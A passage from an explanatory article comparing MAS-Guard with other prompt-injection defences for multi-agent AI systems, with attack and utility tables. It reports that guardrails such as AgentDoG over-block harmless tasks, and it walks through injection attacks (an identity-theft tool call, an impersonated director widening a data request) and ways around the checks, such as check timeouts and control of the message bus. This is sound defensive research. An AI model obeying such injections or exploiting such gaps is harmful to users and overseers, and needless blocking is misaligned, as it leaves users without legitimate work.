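The tests also had no users to approve actions, so the software withheld any action for which MAS-Guard required confirmation. Real users would probably let some harmless tasks go ahead, but some would also approve an attack without reading the request.

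The study also measures utility only in runs without an attack. In one attacked run, the user asked for a summary of recent advances in quantum computing, and an added instruction told the agent to use an identity-theft tool. MAS-Guard blocked the whole message, which prevented the theft but left the user without a summary. The attack figures treat this as a full success. The study does not measure how often an attack leaves a user without a reply, which the kettle shop would want to know about its customers.

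### The rival defences

Oracle's researchers ran eight other safeguards in the same tests. Two of them only change the text the agent reads. Delimiter marks outside text as untrusted, and Sandwich repeats the original task after it. ACI-Sentinel, which An and colleagues proposed, cuts an answer down to the parts relevant to the request. LlamaFirewall combines a prompt-injection detector with checks on the agent's aims and code. *ToolSafe* (2026) and the two versions of AgentDoG use specially trained models to judge an agent's actions.

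FIDES, the approach behind Microsoft's experimental safeguard, changes how the agent handles data. In Oracle's version, the model that plans the work never reads untrusted text from tools or other agents. It sees only a reference to the text, such as a number, which it can pass on without reading the text itself. If the text needs summarising, a separate model without tools does so, and the planning model receives only a reference to the summary.

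The table shows the results with GPT-5.6-Terra. The multi-agent column again weights the four tests by cases.

| Safeguard | Successful attacks, all six tests | Successful attacks, multi-agent tests | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 14.0% | 50.0% |
| MAS-Guard | 4.8% | 5.0% | 48.4% |
| FIDES | 8.2% | 1.4% | 43.3% |
| Delimiter | 9.0% | 12.7% | 45.1% |
| ToolSafe | 10.6% | 10.6% | 40.5% |
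| AgentDoG | 13.0% | 12.8% | 25.5% |
| AgentDoG 1.5 | 19.1% | 11.9% | 37.7% |
| LlamaFirewall | 22.1% | 12.9% | 48.5% |
| Sandwich | 26.3% | 10.7% | 50.1% |
| ACI-Sentinel | 27.8% | 13.6% | 47.2% |

MAS-Guard did best across all six tests overall, but FIDES did better on the four multi-agent tests and, with this model, kept utility on all of them. FIDES's poor overall score on harmless tasks comes from OverThink, where correct answers fell from 81.3 to 49.1 percent. Those tasks require answering questions from retrieved documents, which is hard for a planner that isn't allowed to read them.

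With the other two models, FIDES also had the lower attack rate on the multi-agent tests, at 3.2 percent for Muse-Glimmer-30B and 4.0 percent for Grok-4.3. But it lowered both models' utility on OmniLeak, from 87.4 to 67.5 percent for Grok-4.3. It did little or nothing against the attacks in TAMAS, possibly because many of them arrive in the user's own message, which FIDES does not hide.

FIDES might therefore work better for a company whose employees are the only users and whose agents mostly move data. The kettle shop is a harder case because anyone can write to it and its research agent has to read web pages.

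A strict check can badly disrupt ordinary work, as AgentDoG did in two harmless tests. When a user asked for the name of the Zodiac killer, AgentDoG blocked the web search. In the other test, a user asked the system to look up the departments of five employees and email the list to the company's auditors. AgentDoG 1.5 blocked the database agent's message containing the list, so the notification agent emailed the auditors that the data was unavailable.

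Oracle ran all the competing guardrails itself, and some may do better when used as their developers intended. *ToolSafe* found that stopping an agent at every alarm reduces utility, while telling the agent what is wrong can improve both safety and utility. In most of its tests, Oracle used ToolSafe only to block.

ACI-Sentinel is another example. In An and colleagues' tests, it reduced successful hijacking in AutoGen from 93 to 8 percent on programming tasks. In Oracle's run of ACIArena with GPT-5.6-Terra, it only lowered the attack rate from 24.0 to 22.5 percent. The original version trims what an agent retains after every step, whereas Oracle's version filters the agent's answers before they reach the next agent. The tests also used different models, so it is unclear which result a developer should expect.

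### Which checks did the work

Oracle's researchers also tested MAS-Guard with parts of it switched off, again using GPT-5.6-Terra. In the table, "charter topics" means the model-based check of whether a message fits the sender's and receiver's charters.

| Checks in use | Successful attacks, all six tests | Successful attacks, multi-agent tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 14.0% |
| Fixed rules | 26.4% | 13.3% |
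| Local checks | 7.8% | 10.8% |
| Charter topics | 21.7% | 5.5% |
| Local checks and charter topics | 5.1% | 5.2% |
| All | 4.8% | 5.0% |

Across all six tests, the local checks appear to account for most of the effect, since they suit attacks on a single agent. On the multi-agent tests, the charter topics alone produce nearly all of the effect. In one TAMAS case, an attacker posing as a director of e-learning turned a request about one student's quiz into a request for every student's records. The local checks let the new request through because it looked like an ordinary task, but the charter did not permit it.

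The fixed rules made little difference because most attacks used permitted routes, ordinary text and tools the agents were allowed to use. Oracle's rules covered routes, formats, capabilities and some kinds of content, but not facts such as the size of a refund or whether an email address matches an order. Oracle's researchers still recommend fixed rules because they take few resources to run and enforce a clear ban however a message is worded. In one case, a rule stopped a hijacked agent because the agent's message contained a web address.

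### Hateful, violent and false text

The six tests measure whether an attacker's tool runs, data leaks, a task fails or a model does unnecessary work. An agent could write a racist reply to a customer during any of these tests without changing the attack score, unless the attacker had asked for that reply.

MAS-Guard's built-in list of content that a charter can forbid has a similar gap. It includes passwords, personal and medical data, payment details, web addresses, computer code and hidden instructions, but not hate, violence or self-harm. A developer could describe these missing categories as forbidden topics or add a content classifier as another local check. Either might work well, since MAS-Guard can read messages that never reach the customer. But nobody has tested MAS-Guard for this purpose, and the classifiers that developers might add have done poorly on agent transcripts.

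Fabrication is only slightly better covered. Some attacks in ACIArena are designed to make the system give a wrong answer, but the tests do not cover mistakes that occur without an attack, like the one in the kettle email.

### Charters are only as good as their author

In Oracle's tests, GPT-5.6-Sol wrote the charters and control plane files from each test's public documentation and from sample cases that did not appear in the final test. The charters could therefore cover the kinds of attack that followed. For ACIArena, they forbid leaking the test's invented identities and credentials, contacting outside addresses, refusing tasks without reason and tampering with answers, which closely matches what the attackers try to do.

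For each AgentLeak case, the software wrote a new charter from the test's own list of permitted and forbidden data. Few companies have such a list for each customer request. The drop from 23.1 to 5.0 percent with GPT-5.6-Terra shows how well MAS-Guard enforces an exact policy, but a developer with only a general idea of what is private would probably get a worse result. Even with exact policies, the charter check sometimes blocked a legitimate message, such as a request for a document that contained only permitted data.

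Oracle's researchers accept that, in real use, a developer has to write and maintain the charters, and that a charter can let attacks through if it is too loose or stop ordinary work if it is too strict. The kettle shop would need to revise its charters whenever it gave an agent a new tool or task.

MAS-Guard also assumes that nobody has taken over the software that carries messages between agents. An attacker who controlled it could bypass the checks, so the shop would still need passwords, access limits and separate accounts for its tools.

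In the tests, the checks on messages between agents had 45 seconds to finish. If a check took longer, the message went through unchecked. This is risky because attackers can overload checks that depend on a model's reasoning. A developer can remove the time limit, but then a stuck check could hold up an honest customer's reply.

Oracle has not published the exact prompts for the local checks because attackers could use them to find wording that gets past the checks. It is considering giving qualified researchers access. Without the prompts, others can build a guardrail on the same plan but can't repeat Oracle's experiment exactly.
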